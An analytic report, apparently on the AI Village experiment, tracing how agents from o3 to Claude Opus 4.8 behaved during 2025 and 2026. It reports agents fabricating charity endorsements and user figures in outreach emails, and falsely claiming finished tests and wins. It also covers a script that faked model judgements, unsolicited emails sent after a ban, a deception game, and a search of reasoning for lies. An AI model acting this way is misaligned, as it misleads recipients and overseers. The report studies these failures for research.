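The Village moved on to a daily puzzle game on 3 November and to blogging on 17 November. *The Best Lack All Conviction* records that o3 started a blog, but on 28 November o3's memory still described it as custodian of the poverty project's data system. o3 had also taken the title "divergence cartographer", and one of its last missions was to preserve proof of "multi-container divergence". This seems to have been a new theory of why the agents' computers showed different things, although the agents had found out in May that the computers were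 separate.

o3 knew that it would retire at 2pm that day, although its profile lists it as leaving on 30 November. It spent the final half hour packing its files into an archive for the others. At 1:30pm it opened a session labelled "Check Gmail one last time", and 17 minutes later it checked Gmail again. The last session on its page, at 1:49pm, is labelled "Rebuild final handoff tarball".

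## Autumn 2025: false claims in the agents' emails and reports

In late October 2025, while o3 looked after the poverty project's data, the four Claude agents (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and the newly added Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) tried to find users for the project's benefits screener. In November they promoted a puzzle game in the same way. Tekofsky reports that in about two weeks they tried to send roughly 300 emails to charities and games journalists, and that most of these contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

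The agents had planned to launch the screener on Reddit, but Reddit's network security blocked them on 28 October. Gemini 2.5 Pro called for an immediate switch to email, and by the end of the day the agents had written to more than 50 organisations, according to AI Digest. Gemini couldn't get into its mailbox and spent the day trying to restore access.

### How a rejection became an endorsement

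The only charity to answer was Heifer International, which works on hunger and poverty. Two of its representatives turned the screener down in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 understood its reply, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "engaged with our outreach" and so must have read and reviewed the tool. Heifer had said only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

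Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product. On 29 October the agents sent follow-up emails that cited Heifer as social proof and announced a deadline of "TODAY ONLY".

Sonnet 4.5 added details to the claim as it repeated it. In one email, it wrote that Heifer had found the tool "valuable". In another, to the charity GiveDirectly, it wrote that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but o3 had run that test. It also wrote that Heifer's Senior Director had personally tested the tool.

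Opus 4.1's emails are harder to explain, because it had received its own rejection and read it correctly. It first mixed that rejection with Sonnet 4.5's claim. Dozens of emails later, it was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Tekofsky found both Sonnet 4.5's social proof and Opus's own note of the rejection in Opus's memory, so Opus had the correct information in its prompt each time it wrote. With o3's placeholder data, the note that would have exposed the error had probably disappeared. Tekofsky's best explanation for Opus's emails is "doublethink", meaning that Opus held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

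Agents tend to take their own notes at face value. Kozobarich quotes DeepSeek-V3.2 as saying, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." But this trust doesn't explain which note an agent will rely on when two conflict. An agent writing a promotional email used the more flattering note, perhaps because it suited the email better.

Fewer people could also correct the claim than in June, when people in the chat had at least told the agents that o3's contact list didn't exist. By October viewers couldn't post in the chat, and hardly anyone received the emails.

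### The puzzle game

The puzzle game the agents built was a version of Connections, a New York Times game in which players sort 16 words into four groups. The agents wrote to journalists, podcast hosts and others about it. Nobody had misread a reply this time, so the game is a better test of what each model would invent without a teammate's false claim to build on.

All four agents invented things anyway. Most of them were accurate at first and began making things up after 5 to 10 emails. Sonnet 4.5 did so from the start, telling the gaming channel Wanderbots that it had been following the channel "for years", although it had joined the Village only about six weeks earlier.

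| Agent | Joined | Claim about the benefits screener | Claim about the puzzle game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | Heifer had adopted it and saw potential for addiction recovery programmes | Invented testimonials from teachers and invented player numbers |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Heifer had validated it and was deploying it globally | Many teachers were using it as a daily warm-up |
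| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Heifer's Senior Director had tested it | The agent was a long-time follower of the channel it wrote to |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Heifer had fully adopted it, and one or two more charities were joining | Major healthcare organisations had deployed it nationwide |

According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, the game had had about 25 visitors by the last day.

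The newer Claude models were therefore no more truthful than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in these emails, though not clearly less truthful either. Haiku claimed the most partners and 3.7 Sonnet made up the most detailed evidence, but Tekofsky doesn't count each model's false statements, so the models can't be ranked. She had thought 3.7 Sonnet seemed the most truthful agent in the Village until she read its emails. During the earlier shop contest, though, it had reported sending outreach emails and setting up Instagram and Google pages for its shop, and a fan wrote to tell it that none of this had happened.

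It is less clear whether the habit was specific to Claude. GPT-5 also misrepresented Heifer's reply and made up endorsements in the seven emails it sent. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful. Most of the Claude agents sent 5 to 10 emails before they began inventing things about the game, so seven are too few to show that Gemini would have stayed accurate through fifty. But GPT-5 made false claims within seven emails, so Gemini's record is some evidence that it was less prone to them. o3 sent no outreach emails.

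The number of emails may matter because an agent can copy from its earlier ones, so an exaggeration in one email can become the starting point for the next. The format of a sales email probably contributed too, since a real company would include growth figures and 3.7 Sonnet had none. When it made up its player numbers, its reasoning read only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

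The agents' own figures for the campaign look much better than Tekofsky's. AI Digest's summary, written by a Claude model, puts the number of emails about the game at 120 to 150. According to the summary, all 60 of Haiku's emails to healthcare organisations arrived and only 6 of Opus's 29 bounced. That would make 83 delivered emails before counting any for the screener, compared with Tekofsky's few dozen for both goals. Some of the gap could come from emails that didn't bounce but that nobody read, since many of Haiku's went to "wellness@" addresses at organisations' domains. Haiku may also have miscounted.

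The reported success rate isn't reliable either. The summary presents a 29% click-through rate from the healthcare emails as a success, which would mean about 17 visits from 60 emails. It also attributes 45–57% of the traffic to email, or 11 to 14 of the 25 visitors. With numbers this small, a few agents testing their own links could account for much of the apparent interest.

### Searching the agents' reasoning for lies

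In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the organisers had not noticed a "smoking gun" in the Village, meaning an agent that stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied. The emails led them to look more thoroughly. Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and the Village keeps short summaries of it. The organisers searched 109,000 of these summaries for signs of intentional deception. In February 2026, Tekofsky reported 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to fabricate information and then did so, for example by reporting a fake web address or an action it had never taken.

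A case therefore needed both a stated intention and a false report that followed. Tekofsky doesn't say whether people, a keyword search or another language model went through the summaries, or how the organisers confirmed a match. She also doesn't break down the 64 cases by model, so readers can't tell from them whether newer agents fabricated less.

The 64 cases amount to about one in 1,700 summaries. This rate doesn't show what share of false statements were lies, because much of an agent's reasoning is about where to click or what to type, and summaries of that contain nothing that could be a lie. Comparing the cases with the number of false claims is more useful. More than half of some 300 emails, or over 150, contained at least one false claim. Even if all 64 cases had been among these emails, most of the false emails would have had no stated plan behind them. Tekofsky had found no such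 plan when she first examined the Claude agents' reasoning about the emails.

But a missing plan is weak evidence of an honest mistake. The summaries are shorter than the reasoning and can easily omit a single telling phrase. Models also leave things that influenced them out of the reasoning itself. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model hints and checked whether it mentioned them. It acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful ones in less than 2%. Helpful hints still changed its behaviour, since it rechecked its answers less often after receiving one.

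A search for explicit statements also excludes ambiguous cases. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?* makes this point about a study in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, used human judges to classify the reasoning of OpenAI's models. The judges counted only explicit reasoning about strategic deception, so the programme treats their result as a lower bound. 3.7 Sonnet's note about traction metrics is ambiguous because it shows that Sonnet wanted numbers in the email, but not whether Sonnet knew it had none.

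*When Agents Lie* gives some evidence on the other side. Models played repeated games in which each one wrote a private plan, announced a move and then moved. When they broke their announcements, they had usually stated the deviation in the private plan, and in the conditions with the most deception they had done so in over 90% of cases. Finding no written plan to mislead should therefore make a deliberate lie somewhat less likely. But the games had a separate planning step, whereas an agent in the Village could write an email without ever setting out what it meant the reader to believe.

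The number of lies could also be lower than 64. An agent that decides to use a made-up web address until it finds the real one has stated an intention to fabricate. If it then forgets to replace the address, it meets both conditions without trying to deceive anyone.

The direction of the errors gives more reason for suspicion than the agents' reasoning does. In every example Tekofsky gives from the Claude emails, the false statement made the tool, the game or the sender look better. Careless errors would sometimes have undersold the tool. Binksmith says, anecdotally, that agents seem to hallucinate success much more often than failure. Training could produce such a bias without any plan to deceive, if models get better ratings when they appear to have succeeded.

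Some researchers therefore leave intention out of the definition. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, counts a system as deceptive when it causes people or other agents to hold false beliefs that benefit the system. By that standard, an email about Heifer's "validation" would be deceptive if a reader believed it, whatever Opus 4.1 intended. If intention does matter, the Heifer story probably began as a mistake by Sonnet 4.5 rather than a deception. The later versions, which claimed a global deployment, are harder to excuse as mistakes, because misreading a rejection would not produce that claim.

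### Claude Opus 4's fifty tests

Claude agents also exaggerated in reports on their own work. Tekofsky writes that during the self-made benchmark of July and August 2025, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed over 50 tests when it had done only a fraction of them. Binksmith puts the claim at 95 and says that Opus often did just a small part of a test, such as writing a podcast script without recording the podcast. It also described documents instead of writing them, and built web pages that did nothing. In one case it tried such a page, gave up, and reported success, claiming features the page didn't have. Neither organiser says how many tests it finished.

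Opus 4 had made a more innocent mistake in the shop contest, where it overstated its orders. Binksmith thinks it misread its sales dashboard. A misread screen doesn't explain the podcast, because Opus wrote the script itself and had never made a recording.

AI Digest's automatic summaries nevertheless present the tests as finished. The summary of the goal credits Opus with completing 30 benchmarks by Day 122 and 50 by Day 128, and the whole group with about 95. Opus 4's profile lists 52, repeats the agent's claim of a "100% success rate" and includes a podcast series among its achievements. It also lists 11 tests for Day 122 alone. That is about 16 minutes per test in a three-hour day, and Opus supposedly also produced the podcast series and a library of 51 resources that day.

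Binksmith had corrected the record by then. The AI Village newsletter archive dates his article to 28 August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote both summaries, joined the Village a month later. But the summaries rely on the chat, where Opus had reported its successes at length.

Other false claims of success reached the site in the same way. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.1* page repeats that agent's false claim to have won at Mahjong. The benchmark summary includes praise for 3.7 Sonnet's "autonomous robotics OS". This is probably the controller for wheeled robots that, according to Tekofsky, Sonnet declared a success without having a robot or running any tests. Even the summary of the poverty goal repeats Sonnet 4.5's original mistake that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener".

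The figures for money raised, shirts sold and survey respondents are more reliable, because they come from JustGiving, Printful and a survey service. Counts of finished tests or delivered emails often come only from the agent. The Claude models reported a great deal, and unless somebody checks these counts, a model that reports more will appear to have achieved more.

### New limits on contacting people

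Sage responded to the emails by instructing the agents not to send unsolicited messages to people, according to an undated update to Tekofsky's November article. In December, the agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails, which drew the complaints recorded in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). Tekofsky later named those emails among the reasons for the instruction, so it probably came after them.

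The approval rule that Sage had in place by June 2026 was a stronger safeguard, because a staff member saw each message to a stranger before it went out. But approval mainly protects strangers from unwanted messages. To catch a claim like the one about Heifer, the staff member would have to know what the charity had actually replied. One agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eventually had a rule about truthfulness in its own notes. Its last memory, from February 2026, includes the principle "Evidence, Not Invention", an instruction to leave gaps rather than fill them with made-up material.

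The limits also make it harder to compare these agents with later models, because an agent that can't email dozens of strangers has fewer chances to mislead them. Fewer false emails in 2026 wouldn't by themselves mean that the models had become more honest.

The approval rule also did not block agents from sending emails without approval. According to its profile, Haiku 4.5 did this during a research project in 2026, writing to well-known academics, including the philosopher David Chalmers and several sleep scientists, and had to be told to stop.

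## November 2025 to mid-2026: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and their successors

Sage concluded in its review of the Village's first nine months that agents from late 2025 did much better on long, open-ended goals than those from the spring. Tekofsky, who wrote the review, supports this by comparing three pairs of models.

| Older model | Newer model | What Tekofsky compares |
|---|---|---|
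| o3 | GPT-5.2 | o3 often left its goals for spreadsheets and invented a phone and a budget. GPT-5.2 had done nothing similar. |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro often despaired and gave up. Gemini 3 Pro persisted and expressed no distress. |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Sonnet played 8 chess matches and Opus 15. Sonnet made 8 exhibits for a digital museum of the Village's year and Opus 18. |

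She adds that the newer agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks.

### o3 and GPT-5.2

GPT-5.2 joined on 12 December 2025, about two weeks after o3 retired, so the two never worked on the same goal. By the end of the year, GPT-5.2 had been in the Village for 14 weekdays, or about 55 running hours. o3 would probably also have looked good after three weeks, because it didn't tell the others about its imaginary contact list until about eight weeks after it joined.

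GPT-5.2's later record supports the part of the claim about inventions. The machine-written profile on AI Digest, which covers its work up to November 2026, mentions no imaginary people or resources. GPT-5.2 did make false claims, including one that a scan had come back clean, which it publicly retracted. When it replayed a known solution to the text adventure Zork, it labelled the wins "automation-assisted replay" rather than presenting them as ordinary wins.

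The part about fixation proved less accurate. On 6 July 2026 Sage gave GPT-5.2 the goal of getting as many YouTube views as possible. Its videos showed as unavailable to anyone who wasn't logged in, so it stopped uploading and began testing whether each one would play, using screenshots and file fingerprints as proof. Later it built dozens of small web design demonstrations, each with its own evidence. The YouTube channel had about 188 views in 28 days.

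GPT-5.2's checks at least concerned videos that existed, whereas o3 had searched for weeks for a spreadsheet that probably didn't. But o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 all kept records at the expense of the assigned goal. One instance of each model isn't enough to prove that OpenAI's models share this tendency, but the pattern makes it unlikely that the problem had disappeared from them by December 2025.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5

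The Claude pair is the fairest comparison of the three, because both agents worked on the same goals in the same weeks with much the same tools. But the Opus model is both newer and from Anthropic's larger line of models, so differences in behaviour could come from either factor.

These figures measure only how much the agents produced. Tekofsky doesn't say whether the exhibits were accurate or whether anyone visited them. The chess figures are even weaker, because Binksmith's list of results, which AI Digest reproduces, gives Opus only three finished games, all of them lost, and Sonnet none. The 15 and 8 matches must include many that the agents started and abandoned. Opus made 91 moves in the whole tournament by its own count, about six per match.

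Opus's newsletter is better evidence because readers decided whether to subscribe. Opus joined during the second week of the November blogging goal and gained 98 subscribers in a week, more than any other agent. But it was the newest model in the Village, which may have attracted some curious readers.

On some days in 2026, Opus produced far more output than any agent from 2025 but achieved almost nothing, so counts of output can be misleading. According to AI Digest, when Opus could choose its own goal, it wrote poetry and then short "fragments", as many as 300,000 in one day and 845,000 in total, and announced each thousand. When the goal was to beat games, it solved Wordle and Connections, then ran 57,000 automated arithmetic exercises in a day until Binksmith told it that they did not count.

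Sage also gave Opus the individual goal of gaining newsletter subscribers, and Opus admitted it had "genuinely forgotten" this until Binksmith reminded it. AI Digest dates the reminder to 12 June, but that is probably wrong, because other agents' records show that the individual goals started on 6 July. Opus ended with about 2,100 subscribers. On a reflection day in November, it wrote that it had kept answering "views" when its goal was "subscribers".

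Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, described a similar problem. Kozobarich quotes it as writing that "the hardest skill for an agent is stopping".

### The chess tournament

The agents played on Lichess, a free chess website, from 15 to 19 December. Binksmith listed these results:

| Agent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0 |
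| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No finished games | | |
| GPT-5 | No games | | |

In total, the ten agents finished ten games in 20 running hours. The other agents spent most of their time trying to move the pieces. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* describes how agents clicked on the wrong squares, misread the position and reported that the website was broken. Opus 4.5 went through 28 sessions in a row without making a move by mouse. It then tried the site's API, which lets a program send moves as text, and this worked immediately. Opus had made 8 moves by clicking and finished with 91 moves.

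Nearly every agent had switched within hours. The summary describes the agents as discovering the API independently, but also mentions that a human suggested it. Either way, much of Opus's pace that week came from a change of tools.

DeepSeek, which had no way to click, wrote a program that checked for its turn every 30 seconds and answered automatically. This gave it one of the two best records, although Binksmith first had to supply working login credentials.

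DeepSeek also used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Tekofsky reports that every checkmate in the tournament came from an agent that took its moves from Stockfish. AI Digest credits GPT-5.2 with checkmating Opus, so GPT-5.2 presumably used Stockfish too. In another game, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked Opus to resign, and Opus did.

It isn't clear that anyone cheated. Lichess bans computer-assisted players, but Binksmith had told the agents they could play as long as they only played each other, and neither account of the episode mentions a rule against chess programs. Tekofsky nevertheless lists the episode among those where oversight proved necessary. The results are weak evidence of how well the models play chess, and newer models didn't consistently do better, since Opus 4.5 lost every game it finished.

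In January 2026, Sage added a second copy of Opus 4.5, which works through typed commands. AI Digest's *Opus 4.5 (Claude Code)* reports that this copy took 32 computer actions an hour, compared with 118 for the first. The two seemed about equally competent, so the number of actions an agent takes is a poor guide to what it gets done.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro

The tournament fits Tekofsky's account of the Gemini models. On the last day, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the help desk to fix "game-breaking bugs". When the staff told it to do its best with workarounds, it withdrew to act as historian of the platform's collapse. Gemini 3 Pro kept playing and gave DeepSeek its only loss.

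The week before, Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent two and a half days trying to receive one file by email, Google Drive links and several command-line programs. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), it got the file when Gemini 3 Pro split it into 24 pieces of text and posted them in the chat. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly more resourceful here, but the two models didn't differ in persistence that week, since Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't given up.

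Both models also blamed their computers for their own mistakes. In early December they compiled an "Atlas of Friction", a catalogue of supposed faults with names such as "The Toast Blockade". On 9 December Binksmith told the agents that unexpected behaviour nearly always came from a wrong input, and that the two Geminis were "particularly prone" to misreading it.

Accounts of Gemini 3 Pro's response differ. According to the machine-written profile on AI Digest, it immediately retracted everything, apologised and wrote a guide with the rule "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." Kozobarich and Ophira Horwitz report in their AI Digest guest post on the two Geminis that it first asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, and the volunteer couldn't. Gemini then recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself through rigorous testing, without mentioning Binksmith.

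Both accounts can be true if the retraction followed the test. Asking for an independent check was reasonable, and better than what Gemini 2.5 Pro did in July. The rewritten memory is more worrying, because Gemini would later read that it was good at detecting false bugs when it had needed someone to correct it.

Gemini 3 Pro may also have retained the correction in a strange form, blaming an imaginary person instead of the machine. During the chess tournament, it wrote that "the machine is fine; the operator was clumsy" and asked for the operator to have some coffee. Tekofsky thinks it imagined that a human was operating its computer and getting slow.

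Tekofsky's claim that Gemini 3 Pro showed no distress also needs some qualification. Kozobarich and Horwitz found the model more competent than its predecessor but suspicious of nearly everything. It called managing its inbox a "war of attrition", and its forecasts about AI included that agents would "remain second-class users". These remarks are gloomy, but much milder than a plea for help.

Gemini 3 Pro's best-known shortcut was to archive all its email at once. Binksmith had suggested that the agents empty their inboxes as a side task, because some of them had messages from people who wanted to get in touch. Archiving emptied Gemini 3 Pro's inbox but left the people who had written without an answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 instead built elaborate systems for tracking their contacts.

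Gemini 3 Pro performed best when it could work through typed commands. In a contest based on Juice Shop, a website with deliberate security flaws, it solved all 110 challenges by bypassing the faulty interface. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 also scored 110. When other agents claimed to have solved challenges, Gemini checked the site's records and found that about half were still unsolved. This was an improvement on 2025, when agents had repeatedly accepted each other's reports without checking them.

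### The thank-you emails

On 22 December Binksmith asked the agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents largely ignored this condition and counted the emails they sent. Claude Haiku 4.5 thanked 24 people on the first day and Opus 4.5 thanked 11. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts and received one confirmed warm reply, from someone who runs a chair-caning business.

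The agents followed a procedure called "Law M" to prove that an email had gone out. They looked for Gmail's confirmation and then checked the Sent folder, but they had no way of finding out whether anyone wanted the email. GPT-5.2 told one nonprofit that no reply was needed, even though the goal required confirmation.

In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) used the Village's logs to reconstruct how Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Opus found his email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address. It typed the address, subject and message in three separate computer sessions and pressed Send in a fourth. Opus had sent a similar email 15 minutes earlier to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, who replied only "Stop." Pike responded with a furious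 public post.

Opus 4.5 found real email addresses and checked that its emails had gone out, so it bothered more people than the Claude agents that had invented most of their addresses that autumn. Its message to Pike contained no invented endorsements, though an agent has little reason to invent any in a thank-you note.

The goal, which was to perform as many acts as possible, was partly responsible. Binksmith changed the agents' prompt on 26 December to forbid unsolicited emails, and conceded that Sage should probably have done so during the poverty project. The agents complied at once, but began preparing unsolicited contributions to other people's code instead. Binksmith had to forbid those too, and the agents spent much of the last day on a field guide to "consent-centric kindness".

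Willison objects above all to letting agents email strangers without a human checking first. More accurate emails wouldn't answer that objection.

### The successors

Claude Opus 4.6 joined on 6 February 2026, the last day of a contest to publish breaking news. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the new model won with a story about American sanctions on Iran. Other agents had been working on the contest for days. Gemini 3 Pro had published nothing on 2 February because everything it found was old or unverified. One day is a very short record, but the win at least reflects the work itself, since Opus 4.6 had no reputation in the Village to help it.

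A sabotage game in March 2026 compared more of the newer models. *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* (Tekofsky) describes how 12 agents built a role-playing game together while each secretly rolled a die every morning. An agent that rolled a one was a saboteur for the day and had to slip a reference to an egg into the role-playing game. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote out anyone they suspected.

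Only Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an egg past the group, both on their second attempt. The other agents were scanning new code for words related to eggs, so Opus 4.6 hid its egg as a shape in the game's graphics. Opus 4.5 had tried to add omelettes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro caught it.

The results for the two Opus models suggest that newer models deceive better, but those for the Sonnets suggest the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first refused to sabotage the game, partly because the others might have voted it out, and they later caught it. Sonnet 4.5, which had joined the Village nearly five months earlier, did better, though some of its success may have come from stubbornness. It once announced in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so. According to Kozobarich, Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped logs, and the group still ended the day less sure of its records. GPT-5.2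 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never rolled a one, so the game didn't test how well they deceive.

The agents were also still willing to agree on something false. In a game with secret saboteurs, DeepSeek claimed to have found a hidden pattern of Es and Gs in the spacing of GPT-5's code, and every other agent voted GPT-5 out, although it was innocent. Such a game encourages suspicion, but anyone could have checked the code, whereas o3's contact list had been hard to disprove.

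Gemini 3.1 Pro, which replaced Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March, wrongly declared "CONFIRMED SABOTAGE" in the same game over a code change that looked alarming, and took the blame the next morning. AI Digest describes a more serious error in a later research project. Gemini was supposed to have language models judge 160 items, but it had no way of calling one, so it wrote a script that generated the judgements from its own expectations. GPT-5.5 noticed, and Gemini cheerfully admitted it. o3 had created "synthetic" figures in much the same way in November 2025, but no teammate caught it then.

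GPT-5.4 joined a week after Gemini 3.1 Pro. During the repeat fundraiser of spring 2026, which raised $510, it monitored the Village by repeatedly running the history search. Tekofsky calls this a new kind of busy work and compares it to refreshing a mailbox so that nobody assigns you a new task. The agents of early 2025 probably had no such tool, so they couldn't have wasted time this way.

Tekofsky also writes that GPT-5.4 no longer fell asleep like GPT-4o or repeated itself like GPT-4.1. It was still talkative, sending 14.1 chat messages an hour according to a chart on AI Digest's profile of Gemini 3.1 Pro. That was more than twice the rate of any other agent shown, but far below GPT-4.1's 37.8 during the first fundraiser. Agents could still sleep too long, and Gemini 3.1 Pro once missed a whole day after miscalculating a pause.

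### From imaginary bodies to a suspected simulation

In early 2025, agents sometimes wrote as if they were human and planned to attend their own events and experiments in person. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 agents more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. She quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning as an example: "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation".

She gives no counts, and the clearest examples all come from Gemini models. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe Gemini 3 Pro as believing in a "simulated 2025" and suspect that it distrusted any date later than its training data. A model that has learned nothing about December 2025 may more readily conclude that the date is part of a test than that time has passed. Gemini's suspicion would then come from how Google trained its models and would not be a general consequence of greater ability.

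The reasoning summaries are also uncertain evidence. Kozobarich and Horwitz think a smaller model writes them for the Geminis, because some begin with remarks such as "the user wants me to be Gemini 2.5 today". A phrase like "in this simulation" could therefore come from the summariser. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also used the word "simulation" in its memory, so the summariser is probably not the only source.

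The newer belief is closer to the truth in one respect, because the agents are in an experiment and people do watch them. But their emails reach real people, and an agent that believes it is in a simulation might care less about the consequences. There is no sign that this belief caused the thank-you campaign, in which Claude models sent the most messages.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's memory shows how a belief of this kind can grow out of an ordinary note. During the 2026 fundraiser, Gemini noticed that agents on social networks for AIs were having repetitive conversations, often with themselves. It listed the threads in its memory so that it wouldn't waste time on them. When it later shortened the memory, it rewrote the list as a warning that it had to avoid those threads to prevent "context collapse within the simulation".

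The organisers could trace the warning to its source because they had kept the earlier version of the memory. The rewrite did little harm, since Gemini still avoided the threads it was meant to avoid. But someone who read only the later memory would have taken the warning for a fear about Gemini's sanity, when it had started as advice against pointless posting.

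## 2026: GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at work beside newer models

Two agents from 2025 were still working in late November 2026. According to AI Digest, Gemini 2.5 Pro had by then been active for 2,038 hours and GPT-5 for 1,841. Most of those hours were in 2026, when the Village ran for longer each day.

Both agents kept the same model while the conditions around them changed. They gained more than 30 teammates, nearly all of them newer models, and Sage added a history search and automatic reminders for idle agents. A habit that persisted through these changes probably comes from the model or from the agent's own notes. As with Gemini's breakdown in 2025, the record is not enough to tell which.

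### The Hostile Environment Manifesto

In June 2026 the agents' goal was to beat as many games as they could. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a text adventure. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) counts 58 reports by Gemini of "systemic hostile attacks" in one week and no official attempt at the game. Gemini also wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto", in which it claimed proof of a "hostile, intelligent adversary operating through the system" (quoted by AI Village). It wanted to publish the manifesto on Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant peer-to-peer network, but believed a "Total System Lockdown" was stopping it.

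Gemini had shown the same habit in summer 2025, when it blamed a broken computer for its own misclicks and published a plea for help. Now it blamed an adversary, and this belief was harder to correct because Gemini could take successes as well as failures as evidence for it. When it searched the web for "iptables gui frontend", a tool for changing firewall settings, and got ordinary results, it concluded that the adversary filtered by keyword and that it had found a way round the filter.

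On 22 June Tekofsky asked all the other agents to help Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave them remote access to its computer. She also asked them to stay true to what they thought was logical and real. Fifteen agents responded. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro might be wrong. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it not to take down its firewall, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without asking.

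GPT-5.4 found that Hyphanet's download page loaded normally. Opus 4.6 explained that any firewall would block the connections Gemini was worried about. Gemini then tested its own machine by fetching a web page and simulating a software installation. Both worked, and it announced that it was "formally retracting" its theory.

AI Village reports that the recovery took nine minutes. According to AI Digest, the tests came about an hour after Tekofsky's opening message, so the nine minutes probably cover only the main exchange. Hyphanet was running half an hour later, although several agents had typed into the same terminal at once and produced commands such as "2kdir".

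Gemini's teammates behaved quite differently from those of 2025, who had begun to doubt their own computers when Gemini reported bugs. But this time Tekofsky had given them a strong hint by telling them that Gemini was struggling. Many of the same agents had been in the Village for the preceding weeks, and Gemini's belief had survived until Sage assigned everyone to help.

Accounts differ on how long the recovery lasted. AI Village found the full correction in Gemini's memory a week later and reports that Gemini was again trying to achieve its assigned goals. It was no better at them than before, and it now took everything for a bug instead of an attack. The machine-written profile on AI Digest, which covers a longer period, says the retraction didn't last long. One reason may be that the tests disproved only the network blockade and didn't check whether Gemini's clicks were landing in the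 right place. In November, Gemini twice misread a list and concluded that all its code repositories had vanished.

In a later post comparing the Village with the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI Village suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro may find being a persistent agent an "impossible task", however easy the goal. That would explain why the trouble returns under such different goals, but it fits less well with the four months that followed, when Gemini worked steadily at something it could do by typing.

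### Thousands of chapters and poems

On 6 July Sage gave each agent its own goal, and Gemini's was to write a web serial. It wrote *The Unwanted Hero*, then *Echoes of the Real* and a spinoff called *Cosmos*, and passed 3,000 chapters by mid-October. Its terminal was broken, so it pasted the chapters into the chat. Opus 4.8 acted as publisher, typesetting and retitling the chapters and correcting contradictions in the story.

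Gemini then sped up, taking another serial from chapter 123 to chapter 567 in about three days. It moved on to a poetry collection, which reached its 1,000th poem on 30 October and passed 4,400 by 6 November. Assuming eight-hour days, that is more than one poem a minute. The themes included desserts, sauces and farm tools. Gemini rewrote a poem called "The Financier" at least 23 times, and Opus kept finding duplicate titles in the collection.

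Nothing in Gemini's 2025 record resembles this output, but the model needn't have changed to produce it. Most of its earlier goals had required accurate clicking, whereas for the serial it only had to write text, and a newer model did almost everything else. Newer models also produced text in bulk. Claude Opus 4.5 had written 845,000 "fragments" earlier in the year, and AI Digest records that Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose goal was to gain followers on a social network, wrote a 239-chapter thesis on hardware physics in one morning.

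### GPT-5's certificates

From late August, GPT-5 waited for each of Gemini's new chapters to load for the first time, posted a notice that it had, issued a certificate, and then checked its own checks. AI Digest reports that at one point GPT-5's records were 13-byte files with their own certificates. When the agents' automatic publishing system stopped working in October, GPT-5 found another way to reach the files and certified hundreds of chapters in batches of ten.

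The certificates didn't reliably show that a chapter had loaded. GitLab, which hosted the pages, often served a 3,725-byte error page in place of a missing chapter. GPT-5 repeatedly recorded the error page as the chapter and then had to correct itself in public. Even an accurate certificate showed only that a page had loaded, so it couldn't reveal a duplicate title or a contradiction in the plot, both of which Opus found by reading.

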